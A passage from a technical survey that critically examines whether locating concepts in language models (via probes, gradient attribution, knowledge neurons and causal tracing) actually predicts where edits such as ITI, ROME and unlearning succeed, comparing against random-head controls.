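where π₀ is the original model's probability for an answer and π the edited model's. With τ = 0.1 the target is 5, so training tries to multiply the odds of the truthful answer against the untruthful one by *e*⁵, or about 148. Stopping at a target limits how far the model drifts in other respects.

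To confine the edit to a set *S* of heads, they gave it nearly the same form as ITI. Let *o* be the outputs of all the heads in a block, joined end to end, and W*ₕ* the output weights of head *h*. The two edits add these terms to the activation:

ITI: α Σ W*ₕ* *θₕ*

trained edit: (*a* · *o*) Σ W*ₕ* *bₕ*

Both sums run over the heads in *S*. In ITI, *θₕ* comes from the difference in means and α is a fixed strength. In the trained edit, *a* and *bₕ* are learned, and the strength *a* · *o* varies with the input.

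Training the edit at all heads gave a nearly perfect balance of truthful and informative answers, far better than ITI. Training it at only the 16 heads chosen by probes worked about as well, but so, often, did training it at the same random sets of heads that had failed under ITI. The success of the probe-chosen heads is therefore weaker evidence for the location than it would be alone.

Wang and Veitch then limited the edit to a single head. They tried 24 randomly chosen heads, and for 5 of them, editing that head alone matched editing the whole model. None of the five had high probe accuracy.

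The single-head result nearly implies the result for random sets of 16. If 5 in 24 heads are good enough alone, a random set of 16 contains at least one of them about 98% of the time. The same rate suggests that about 200 of the model's 1,024 heads would be good enough, though with only 24 trials the number could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 430. The other 19 heads tested were not good enough alone, so location still matters when only one head is used, but probe accuracy is a poor guide to which head to choose.

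The edit isn't fully local, because Wang and Veitch restrict only *b* to the chosen heads. The vector *a* still takes input from all 32 heads in the block, so an edit at one head can use what the other 31 have computed. One head's output weights are evidently enough to write the change into the activation, but the experiment doesn't show that one head's own output contains enough information to determine when to apply it. This fits Hsu and colleagues' finding that a trained rule for the steering strength made even random directions fairly effective.

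The heads chosen by probes did slightly better only when the model had to rank given answers instead of writing its own. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may have more to do with what the model "knows" than with what it generates, but they don't regard this as rigorous evidence either.

### What a successful edit shows

A successful edit shows that changing the chosen location is enough to change the behaviour. Calling that location special also requires knowing how often the same edit succeeds elsewhere.

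Suppose an edit always succeeds when the concept is in the chosen heads. If it also succeeds at nine in ten random sets of heads, its success multiplies the odds that the concept is in the chosen heads by only 1/0.9, or about 1.1. If it succeeds at one random set in twenty, the factor is 20. A more powerful edit succeeds at more random sets, so its success is weaker evidence of where the concept is. Optimised edits at 16 heads seem closer to the nine-in-ten case.

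A location in the network can also be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary for it. Wang and Veitch point out that monitoring a model's truthfulness through a few heads requires those heads to be unique, or at least necessary. Otherwise, a change elsewhere could alter the behaviour unnoticed.

The experiment covers only one model and one concept. Truthfulness is a broad tendency, and something as narrow as the name of a city may be editable from fewer places. But one counterexample is enough to show that a successful edit can't by itself establish where a concept is located.

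### Whether weak edits escape the objection

Su and colleagues report no comparison with random heads for any of their concepts. They acknowledge that they have not established causality and that their sets may include too many or too few heads. The objection therefore applies to their claim that knowledge is sparsely encoded in the heads they find. It applies less to head relevance vectors, because Park and colleagues did run random orders.

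SAMI has one advantage over an optimised edit, which is that it can do less. Reversing a head adds −2*a*ₕ to the activation, so it can only take away what the head was already contributing, whereas the trained edit can write something new. One would expect rescaling to fail at most heads, and *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) found that it usually does.

They score a head by how much of its output they can reconstruct from the vectors that the model's final layer uses for words related to a concept. They then reverse or amplify the top heads. For comparison, they do the same to ten random sets of unselected heads, each with as many heads in each layer as the selected set. In Mistral 7B, reversing the top 32 heads for toxic language reduced toxic answers to 49% of their original number on one benchmark and 66% on another. For the random sets, the medians were 95% and 113%.

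Basile and colleagues saw the same contrast in LLaVA, a model that describes images. Reversing 16 heads removed nearly all colour words from its captions and kept caption quality above 80% of the original. The random sets match the selected heads layer by layer, so the choice of layers cannot explain the difference. Reversing five random heads in Gemma would therefore probably have left most of the French answers in French, though this is untested.

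The choice of heads and the edit are still related, because heads whose outputs consist largely of colour words will naturally produce fewer of them when reversed. The control shows that these heads carry the signal and most others do not, but not that these heads hold the model's knowledge of colour or that an optimised edit elsewhere would fail.

Edits that add a vector fall somewhere in between. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) adjusts individual entries of the activations and reports an average accuracy on Gemma 2 9B of 83.96% with selected entries and 79.08% with random ones. Replacing the adaptive edit with a fixed vector lowered accuracy by only 1.91 points, so the choice of location mattered more there than the form of the edit.

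Comparing steering locations without randomly chosen heads as a control can mislead if the steering strength changes too. *LocUS* (Tallini, Basile and colleagues, 2026) lowered a toxicity score from 0.237 to 0.003 by steering 42 of Mistral's 1,024 heads, and to 0.060 by steering every block. But the researchers raised the strength at the 42 heads from 2 to 29.4 to keep the total size of the edit the same. The model's text also became less fluent.

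An edit can work at random heads even when it involves no training. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) tested 12 ways of selecting 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. They forced the selected heads to attend to the part of the image with the right answer, then to a part with a wrong one, and measured the difference in the probability of the right answer. None of the 12 sets clearly beat random sets matched by layer. The difference ranged from −0.34 to 0.84 across individual random sets, so a comparison with only one random set depends heavily on which set is drawn.

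This edit has no trained parameters, but it specifies which positions the heads attend to. Plausibly, an edit that supplies outside information can work through many heads, whereas rescaling depends on the information a head already carries.

Kadir and Sonntag also tested whether the heads were necessary, by blocking their attention to the image. Two of the selected sets stood out in this test, though they had looked ordinary in the test of sufficiency. Blocking either one lowered the probability of the right answer by about 0.12, compared with almost nothing for 250 random sets, a difference of 17 to 19 standard deviations.

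Heads that represent a concept are not always the ones that matter most for a task. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) had 17 language models complete sequences with an abstract pattern, such as AAABAAA. Removing the heads that best represented the pattern across languages and formats lowered accuracy by up to 20.7 points more than removing the same number of random heads. Removing heads chosen by their causal effect on the answer lowered it by up to 42.6 points more than removing random heads.

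Pinier and colleagues also found heads in every model that attend mainly to the odd element out, such as the B in AAABAAA. Over most of the range they tested, removing these heads did less harm than removing random ones.

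## Scoring neurons and weights by gradient

Researchers can also edit single neurons, but models have far more neurons than attention heads. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons and 1,024 heads. The direct way to test a neuron is activation patching, which replaces its activity in one run with its activity from a run on another input and measures the change in the output. Each test takes a separate run, and each neuron is tested separately at each token. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion tests for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights.

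Estimating with gradients takes less computation because one backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every neuron. These are gradients of the network itself, unlike those in the AGOP.

### Three scores

Let M(*a*) be the quantity of interest, such as the probability of the right answer, when a neuron's activity is *a*. Let *a*₀ be a comparison value, either zero or the activity on another input. The true effect of the change is M(*a*) − M(*a*₀). The three scores estimate it from the slope M′:

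gradient times activation: *a* · M′(*a*)

integrated gradients: (*a* − *a*₀) · ∫₀¹ M′(*a*₀ + *t*(*a* − *a*₀)) d*t*

attribution patching: (*a* − *a*₀) · M′(*a*₀)

Gradient times activation uses the slope at the neuron's actual activity, *a*. Integrated gradients uses the average slope between the comparison value, *a*₀, and *a*. Attribution patching takes *a* from a clean input and *a*₀ from a corrupted one, and uses the slope from the corrupted run.

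Suppose the activity *a* goes from 0 to 2 and the output is min(*a*, 1). The slope is 1 up to *a* = 1 and 0 after that.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | 1 − 0 | 1 |
| Gradient times activation | 2 × 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 × ½ | 1 |
| Attribution patching | 2 × 1 | 2 |

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients and used this function to show how the plain gradient can miss an effect. When only one neuron varies, integrated gradients is exact, because adding up the slope along the path gives the total change in the function. In practice, one has to approximate the integral. With 20 evenly spaced points, the approximation gives 0.9 or 1.0, depending on the slope used at the kink.

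Attribution patching uses the slope from only one run, so the choice of run matters. Kramár and colleagues use the clean run, where the slope is 0 in this example. Their estimate of the effect would therefore be 0, while the original version's estimate is twice the true effect.

### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) used integrated gradients to look for neurons that express particular facts. They worked with BERT, a language model that fills in blanks such as "The capital of Ireland is __" and has 12 blocks of 3,072 neurons each. For each neuron, they raised its activity from zero to its actual value in 20 steps and added up the gradients of the right answer's probability.

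For each prompt, the researchers kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top neuron. Some of these might respond to the prompt's wording or grammar, so they compared about nine paraphrases per fact and kept only neurons that passed in most of them. This assumes that paraphrases of a fact share its neurons. They started by requiring 70% of the paraphrases, then moved that threshold in steps of five points until the facts in a relation had between two and five neurons on average. The resulting average of 4.13 neurons per fact is therefore largely a product of this tuning rather than a finding about BERT.

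Two facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts with different relations shared 0.09. Ranking neurons by activity alone gave overlaps of 2.85 and 1.92, so the gradient evidently helped separate neurons tied to a fact from neurons that are active on most prompts.

Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activity raised it by 31.17%. For neurons ranked by activity alone, zeroing lowered the probability by 1.47% and doubling lowered it by 1.27%. The zeroing result is weak confirmation, because the score already estimates the effect of setting a neuron to zero. Doubling is a better test because it takes the activity outside the range used to compute the score.

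To update a fact, Dai and colleagues changed the output weights of about four neurons:

new output weights = old output weights − *t* + 8*t*′

where *t* and *t*′ are the model's vectors for the old and new answers. They left out neurons that many other facts with the same relation shared. The edit changed the model's answer for 48.5% of the facts and produced the intended answer for 34.4%. The same edit at random neurons changed 4.7% of the answers and never produced the intended one. This control may be weaker than it looks. A neuron's output weights affect the activation only in proportion to its activity, and random neurons may have been nearly inactive on these prompts. A comparison with equally active neurons would have been fairer.

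To erase a whole relation, the researchers set the output weights of its 20 most frequent neurons to zero and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gives the right answer less probability. Erasing people's work locations raised perplexity from 58 to 140 for that relation and by 10.1% for others. Erasing birthplaces raised it from 1,450 to 2,996 for that relation and by only 1.1% for others. But if the researchers computed perplexity over the answers alone, BERT typically gave the correct birthplace a probability of about 1 in 1,450 before the edit, so it would have predicted very few of these birthplaces correctly to begin with.

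### The same procedure applied to grammar

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies the procedure to grammar instead of facts, using sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" has to agree with a noun, as in "those horses". In BERT, the procedure found one neuron for the singular and another for the plural. It found the plural neuron for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun, and the singular neuron for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% of those with "that".

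Setting the plural neuron to zero also made other plural words less likely, including "both" and "several", which the search had not used. But it had the same effect on "scattered", which tends to occur with a plural noun but doesn't require one. Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron tracks which words occur together rather than the grammatical rule.

The edits rarely changed which word the model gave the higher probability. On four sets of sentences, suppressing the neurons lowered the share of correct choices by 2.0 to 5.2 percentage points. Niu and colleagues cite earlier tests of editing facts through knowledge neurons in two larger models, where the success rate ranged from 1.66% to 47.86%.

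These results are compatible with the large changes in probability that Dai and colleagues reported. If the right answer has a probability of 0.60 and the runner-up 0.20, a 29% decrease brings the right answer down to about 0.43, so it remains the model's answer. The selected neurons contribute to the prediction, but the rest of the network can usually produce the same answer without them.

Niu and colleagues also tested ROME, a method that uses a formula to rewrite a weight matrix in one MLP. After one edit, GPT-2 XL named Rome as the capital of Canada but still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. They conclude that MLPs hold patterns of word use instead of knowledge.

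That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. An MLP could hold both facts and grammar, so finding neurons for grammar doesn't show that facts are stored elsewhere. An edit that fails to carry over to a rewording may have missed other places that hold the same fact. The results show that a high score, even one that is stable across paraphrases, doesn't reliably mean that editing the neuron will change the answer.

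### How far attribution patching can be wrong

Attribution patching needs the least compute of these ways to estimate the effect of swapping one input for another. Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, the post that introduced it, uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which a model should continue with "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the right answer becomes "John". One forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass on the corrupted prompt are enough to score every head and neuron. Nanda estimates that, for the heads of GPT-2 XL and a 100-token prompt, this is about 30,000 times faster than patching them one at a time.

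According to *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), the score multiplies two factors so that a neuron scores high only if its activity differs between the two prompts and the output is sensitive to that difference. The score therefore leaves out neurons that matter equally for both prompts, such as any that detect that the next word should be a name. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) found that the score was better on average than slower methods at recovering known circuits, the sets of connected parts that carry out a task.

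Kramár and colleagues describe two ways the score can miss an important part. One is saturation, as in the flat section of min(*a*, 1). It often occurs in attention, where a weight close to 0 or 1 barely responds to small changes. The other is cancellation. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later blocks, for a true effect of 0.1. If the linear estimate puts the indirect effect at −1.0, the score is zero. To reduce these errors, they recompute the attention weights exactly and repeat the backward pass, each time removing the gradient through a different block. They still recommend checking the highest-scoring parts by actually patching them.

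Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured attribution patching's errors on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five parts with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7.41% to 68.65% of the spread of true effects. Most of this error came from how the rest of the network responded to the change. The curvature of the neuron's own activation function barely correlated with the curvature that mattered for the error (r = 0.04).

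They correct the score by adding a second-order term:

(*a* − *a*₀) · M′(*a*₀) + ½(*a* − *a*₀)² · M″(*a*₀)

This lowered the error in Llama 3.1 8B from 19.78% to 8.42% on the task with the two names. Splitting the change into five steps and correcting each one lowered it to 3.54%. In the example of min(*a*, 1), the second-order term is zero, so a single correction would leave the score at 2. With five steps, the slopes are 1 at 0, 0.4 and 0.8, and 0 at 1.2 and 1.6, so the score is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, close to the true effect of 1.

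The correction helps much less on factual prompts. In Llama, it reduced the error only from 53.19% to 48.69%. On three smaller models, even integrated gradients with ten steps left errors of 32% to 64% on these prompts, although the method should approach the true effect as the steps become finer. Some of the error on factual prompts probably comes from something other than curvature.

### Changing many neurons together

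All the scores so far estimate the effect of changing one neuron while the others stay free to respond. An edit usually changes several neurons, and their effects need not add up. To second order, if neuron *i* changes by δᵢ, the combined effect is

Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Hᵢᵢδᵢ² + Σᵢ﹤ⱼ Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ

where gᵢ is the slope for neuron *i* and H contains the second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the first sum, and Zhang and Wang's correction adds the second. The last sum describes how pairs of neurons interact. It grows with the number of pairs, which is 19,900 for 200 neurons.

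Suppose the output is min(*a*₁ + *a*₂, 1) and both activities go from 0 to 1. Changing either neuron or both raises the output by 1. Attribution patching scores each neuron correctly but predicts a combined effect of 2. With ten such neurons it would predict 10, and the true effect would still be 1. If the output is *a*₁ × *a*₂ instead, changing both neurons raises it by 1, but changing either alone does nothing. Both scores are therefore zero, and a ranking by single scores would never select this pair.

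Integrated gradients gives the right total in both cases if all the activities move together from their old values to their new ones. Each neuron gets 0.5, so the two scores add up to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. But 0.5 is not the effect of changing either neuron alone, and a neuron's score depends on which others change with it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes a version used for large models, which scores all parts at once by averaging the gradient along a path between the corrupted and clean inputs.

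Nanda warns that attribution patching is badly suited to studying several activations at once, because it holds everything else fixed. The 100 highest-scoring neurons may therefore be good candidates for editing, even if their scores poorly predict the effect of editing all 100 together.

### Small sets of neurons with large effects

Using the scores only to rank neurons, and then testing the whole selected set, avoids relying on such forecasts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They used sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete". They set all unselected MLP neurons to their average activity and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. They also did the reverse, setting only the selected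 neurons to their averages.

About 200 neurons, counting the same neuron at two tokens as two, were enough to preserve nearly all of the preference, and averaging just those neurons removed nearly all of it. The attention heads kept working normally, so the result concerns only what the MLPs contribute. Selecting entries of the MLP's output vector instead of neurons required about 100 times as many.

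To rank the neurons, they used relevance patching (RelP), which multiplies the change in activity by a slope from a simplified copy of the network. The copy keeps the attention weights fixed and replaces each nonlinear function with a straight line through zero that gives the same output for the current input. For min(*a*, 1) at *a* = 2, this line has a slope of ½, giving the correct score of 2 × ½ = 1. RelP needs one backward pass, compared with ten for their version of integrated gradients, and found smaller sets of neurons that worked as well. However, its rules depend on how a network carries out a calculation, and Sundararajan and colleagues had shown that related methods can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function.

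The two methods can also agree closely. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports a set of 18 neurons in a Pythia model with a billion weights that all rank in the top 35 by both RelP and integrated gradients. The candidates came from RelP, so its high rankings are expected, but the agreement with integrated gradients is reassuring.

Arora and colleagues tested a chat version of Llama on 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Rescaling a single neuron in block 23 changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. For the Dallas question, they used RelP to select 257 neurons, then picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Rescaling five of the groups changed the top answer in the expected way. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model answer with the capitals of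 other states. Rescaling the "state" group had no such effect, even though the researchers could choose any multiplier from −4 to 4. It is unclear how many of the other 234 neurons fit this explanation.

### Neurons for a whole concept

These methods score neurons on particular prompts. *NEAT* (Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra, 2025) instead looks for neurons that represent a broad concept, such as hate speech, and scores them without gradients. It averages the last block's activations over 2,000 hateful comments, feeds the resulting vector into the model as if it were a token, and switches off one neuron at a time. A neuron's score is the total change, up or down, in the log-probabilities of a list of hateful words. The compute needed for scoring depends on the number of neurons but not on the number of comments, because a single vector represents all the comments.

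Kavuri and colleagues switched off the ten highest-scoring neurons in a 36-block version of GPT-2, which lowered the average probability of the last word in ten hateful sentences to about 0.000005. They conclude that these neurons are strongly associated with hate speech. But GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so random guessing would give each token a probability of about 0.00002, four times as high. The sentences' endings also seem to have been very predictable, since the model still gave the last word an average probability of 98.7% when the researchers instead switched off ten neurons with large output weights. The edit therefore looks more like general damage than the removal of a concept. A test on ordinary sentences would settle this, but the main experiments don't include one.

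The results for gender are more specific. The researchers gave the model short biographies and compared the total probabilities of masculine and feminine words as the next token. Switching off a single "female" neuron lowered accuracy on women's biographies from 95.08% to 13.93%, while accuracy on men's fell only from 98.37% to 97.64%. The model then gave masculine words the higher probability for nearly everyone. The neuron evidently promotes feminine words, which is what the score selects for, but the model may still represent the person's gender in its activations.

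Kavuri and colleagues also used pairs of sentences that differ in whether they fit an Indian stereotype. The unedited model preferred the stereotype in 61.3% of pairs, and switching off one "male" and one "female" neuron lowered this to 50.6%. They treat 50% as the ideal, but a model that could no longer tell the sentences apart would also score 50%. Switching off random neurons would have been a useful control.

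### From neurons to weights

Gradients can also select individual weights. To make a model forget something, one can compute a loss on the material to be forgotten and another on the material to be kept, then train only the weights θᵢ for which

|∂L_forget / ∂θᵢ| is large and |∂L_keep / ∂θᵢ| is small

Suppose one weight has a gradient of 0.9 on the material to be forgotten and 0.8 on the material to be kept, and a second weight has gradients of 0.5 and 0.05. Choosing by the gradient on the material to be forgotten alone would favour the first weight, but changing it would probably do a lot of harm elsewhere. The second weight is the better choice when both gradients are considered.

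SalUn, a method by Fan and colleagues for image classifiers and image generators, scores weights using only the gradient on the material to be forgotten. It typically sets the threshold at the median, which selects half of the weights and so does little to narrow down where a concept is. MemFlex, a method for language models, also uses the gradients on the material to be kept, so that training can avoid weights that both kinds of material depend on.

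A weight's gradient measures something different from the neuron scores. For the weight between a neuron with activity *a* and an output entry with gradient *g*, the gradient is *a* × *g*. This product doesn't include the weight's own value, so a weight of zero, which contributes nothing, can score as high as a large one. A large gradient means that a small change to the weight would quickly alter the output, so it is more direct evidence that the concept can be edited there than that training stored it there.

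Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur (2025), in *SIMU*, combine the two approaches by using integrated gradients to choose neurons and then training weights. Within the MLPs, they train only the output weights of the chosen neurons, but they also train all the attention layers. They compare this with the same training without selecting neurons.

With the selection, the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model still answered 20% of the questions it should have forgotten about a set of invented authors, compared with 10.25% without it, and 78.00% of the questions it should have kept, compared with 72.25%. A weaker edit to any part of the model could produce the same trade-off. The results on a second benchmark are more convincing because the selection raised the share of correct answers to questions it should have kept from 62.12% to 71.49%, and neither version answered any of the questions it should have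 forgotten. However, the main experiments do not include randomly chosen neurons, and training fewer weights might preserve more knowledge regardless of which weights are chosen.

The formula that Agarwal and colleagues print also leaves it unclear which neurons they selected. Dai and colleagues integrated the gradient of the right answer's probability, so a high score meant that a neuron supported the answer. Agarwal and colleagues integrate the gradient of the loss, which rises as that probability falls, and still keep the highest scores. As printed, the formula selects neurons that lower the probability of the answers the model is meant to forget. If their code follows the formula, the benefit probably came from limiting how many neurons they trained, not from finding the ones that held the information.

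## Whether the located layer is the best layer to edit

Unlike gradient scores, causal tracing intervenes on the network. It usually intervenes on whole blocks, which papers on the method call layers. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to decide where to rewrite a fact with ROME, the editing formula that Niu and colleagues later tested. The 2022 paper made locate-then-edit the standard way to change a fact, and recent methods such as *Moir* (2026) still choose their layers by causal tracing.

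### Tracing the Space Needle

Hase and colleagues illustrate causal tracing with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". They use GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers. In a clean run, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. In a second run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the tokens in "The Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001. In a third run, they keep the noise but put back the clean value of one internal state, then let the rest of the network compute as usual. The tracing score is the share of the loss that this restores:

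(probability after restoring − probability with noise) / (clean probability − probability with noise)

If restoring a state raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.462, the score would be 0.461 / 0.922, or 0.5.

Restoring a single MLP's output usually has little effect, because it is only one term in a long sum. Researchers therefore restore several neighbouring layers together. With a window of five layers, the score for layer 10 covers layers 8 to 12, so it can't be used to identify a single layer.

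Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 activation at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Activations at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect in the last layers, as one would expect.

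From these results, Meng and colleagues hypothesized that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well.

### Rewriting the fact with ROME

ROME treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, W, as a lookup table. The neurons' activities at the subject's last token form a key *k*, and the MLP's output W*k* is the value stored under that key. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first uses gradient descent to find a value *v* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output. It then computes the new matrix directly:

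new W = W + (*v* − W*k*)(C⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

The matrix C describes which keys are common in ordinary text and steers the change away from them. The added matrix has rank one, so it responds to a single direction of the key.

Suppose C and W are both 2 × 2 identity matrices, *k* is (1, 0) and *v* is (0, 3). The old value is (1, 0), so the edit has to add (−1, 3) for this key. The new W is [[0, 0], [3, 1]], which gives (0, 3) as intended. The key (0, 1) still gives (0, 1). But a subject with the key (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with the edited key, has its value changed from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 2.6). An edit can therefore also change the values of subjects with similar keys.

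Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their dataset of false statements. In GPT-2 XL, the edit made the false answer more probable than the true one in 100.0% of cases, and in 96.4% when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the true answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Fine-tuning one layer also made the false answer more probable in every case, but lowered the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%.

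Meng and colleagues then repeated the edit at different layers and tokens. The edit carried over best to rewordings of the fact when they made it at the subject's last token in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18, near the peak in the traces. They took this to confirm that tracing had located where the model stores facts. However, both results were averages over many facts, so they do not show whether tracing a particular fact helps choose where to edit it.

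### A test fact by fact

Hase and colleagues took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. Many had their highest tracing scores outside layers 4 to 9, the usual range for editing this model. For each fact, they used ROME at nine layers (1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28) and compared the tracing score at the edited layer with the success of the edit. They measured success by how far the probability of the false answer rose, as a share of the largest possible rise:

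(probability after the edit − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

At layer 6, the default for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between the two scores was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. If tracing found the best places to edit, the correlation should have been clearly positive.

Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to the results from all layers together. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success. Adding the tracing score raised this to 94.8%, while the tracing score alone explained 1.6%. They conclude that edit success is essentially unrelated to where causal tracing locates the fact.

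### How much there was to explain

The 94.7% needs careful interpretation because ROME worked at almost every layer tested, with an average edit score of 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last.

ROME changes the MLP's output at the subject's last token, and only attention in a later layer can carry that change to the end of the prompt. No attention follows the last layer's MLP, so an edit there can hardly work unless the prompt ends with the subject.

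This one bad layer could account for nearly all of the 94.7%. The prediction errors that Hase and colleagues report imply a total variance of about 0.10. If the eight other layers averaged 0.98 and the last averaged 0, the difference between them would contribute

(1/9) × (8/9) × 0.98² ≈ 0.095

or roughly 94% of the total. So the regression mainly shows that one should not edit the last layer, and says little about how to choose among the others.

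The choice of layer explained all but 5.3% of the variance in edit success, and the tracing score explained about a fiftieth of the remainder. Most edits scored close to the maximum, so even a good locating method would have had little variation to predict.

The negative result also holds on measures where edit success varied more. For the change in probability on reworded prompts, the layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, and adding the tracing score raised this to 30.3%. For an average that also counted the effect on similar subjects, adding the score raised the figure from 62.0% to 62.9%, and higher tracing scores tended to go with slightly worse edits at most layers.

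The result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, and for a locating method that sets MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them. Among the 74 facts with the most concentrated traces, the tracing score again added only 0.2 percentage points, which suggests that tracing doesn't fail just because most facts are spread over many layers.

Another weakness is that the regressions have no term for the fact. They compare different facts at the same layer, but someone correcting a fact has to compare layers for that fact. If firmly learned facts have high tracing scores and are also hard to edit, comparing facts could hide a positive relationship between tracing score and edit success across the layers of a single fact. The experiment refutes the assumption that an edit works only where tracing finds the fact, but it is weaker evidence that tracing could never help to choose between two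 usable layers.

### Four other kinds of edit

Inserting a false answer may be too different from what causal tracing does, so Hase and colleagues tried four other edits. Their example prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", where the right answer is Spain and the false answer in the original task was Sweden.

Tracing Reversal trains the model to give the answer it gave when noise hid the subject. Fact Erasure lowers the probability of "Spain", and Fact Amplification raises it. Fact Forcing also raises the probability of "Spain", but with noise added to the subject, as in causal tracing.

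The table shows how much of the variance in edit success the layer explains, first alone and then with the tracing score. The last two columns are for fine-tuning five neighbouring layers with a limit on how much each weight can change.

| Edit | ROME, layer | ROME, layer and tracing | Fine-tuning, layer | Fine-tuning, layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answer | 94.7% | 94.8% | 77.5% | 77.7% |
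| Tracing Reversal | 29.4% | 31.0% | 75.1% | 75.2% |
| Fact Erasure | 85.7% | 85.8% | 69.8% | 70.0% |
| Fact Amplification | 88.0% | 88.0% | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| Fact Forcing | 42.2% | 42.5% | 63.4% | 66.6% |

The largest increase is 3.2 points, for Fact Forcing with fine-tuning. Hase and colleagues attribute this increase to the noisy input. The direction of the edit can't explain it, since erasing and amplifying a fact gave similar results, and the choice of answer also made little difference.

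The result makes sense because a weight edit in Fact Forcing has almost the same goal as restoring an activation, which is to recover the right answer despite the noise. Fact Forcing has little practical use, though, since nobody needs a model to recognise a garbled subject in this way. Even for this task, always choosing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose one.

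### Why an edit can work somewhere else

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers have contributed. For example, if layers 5 to 9 together add 6 points in favour of "Seattle" and an edit at layer 17 adds 10 in favour of "Paris", the model answers "Paris" even though the 6 points for "Seattle" remain. They summarize the hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

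This is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle layer could hold a given fact. Hase and colleagues find it surprising, though, because arbitrarily swapping a transformer's layers does great damage, which suggests that it matters where information enters the sum. They leave the hypothesis for others to test.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a more specific mechanism, in which a rank-one edit can activate a dormant pathway through an MLP whether or not the fact is stored there. ROME also optimizes its value *v* for whichever layer it edits, so it has much the same freedom as the trained edits that succeeded at randomly chosen attention heads.

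Hase and colleagues conclude that causal tracing and editing answer different questions. They still credit tracing with showing that the subject's last token is important. ROME works better on average at that token than at others.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found the same pattern in models that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and much worse at tokens after the subject. The best layers overlapped with the traced ones but did not match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by trying them.

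### Trying the layers instead

In other experiments, the choice of layer may matter more. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited every fact at every layer with a variant of ROME, then compared the best layer for each fact with the single layer that worked best on average. Across five datasets and three models, the single layer usually did nearly as well, with success mostly above 95%.

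The main exception was WikiBio, a dataset of biographical statements. In GPT-2 XL, editing the best layer for each fact gave an average success of 0.89, compared with 0.83 for the best single layer and 0.69 for the layer chosen by causal tracing. In Google's Gemma 3 12B, the figures were 0.93, 0.85 and 0.68. Datta and colleagues chose the best single layer on the same facts they used to test it, which gives it an advantage. But they found that a layer chosen on separate facts usually works well on new ones. Testing layers on a small set of other facts may therefore be more useful than tracing the fact to be changed.

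The best layers to edit also differ between models. *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (2024) reports that earlier layers of Llama 3 may be better to edit than people had assumed.

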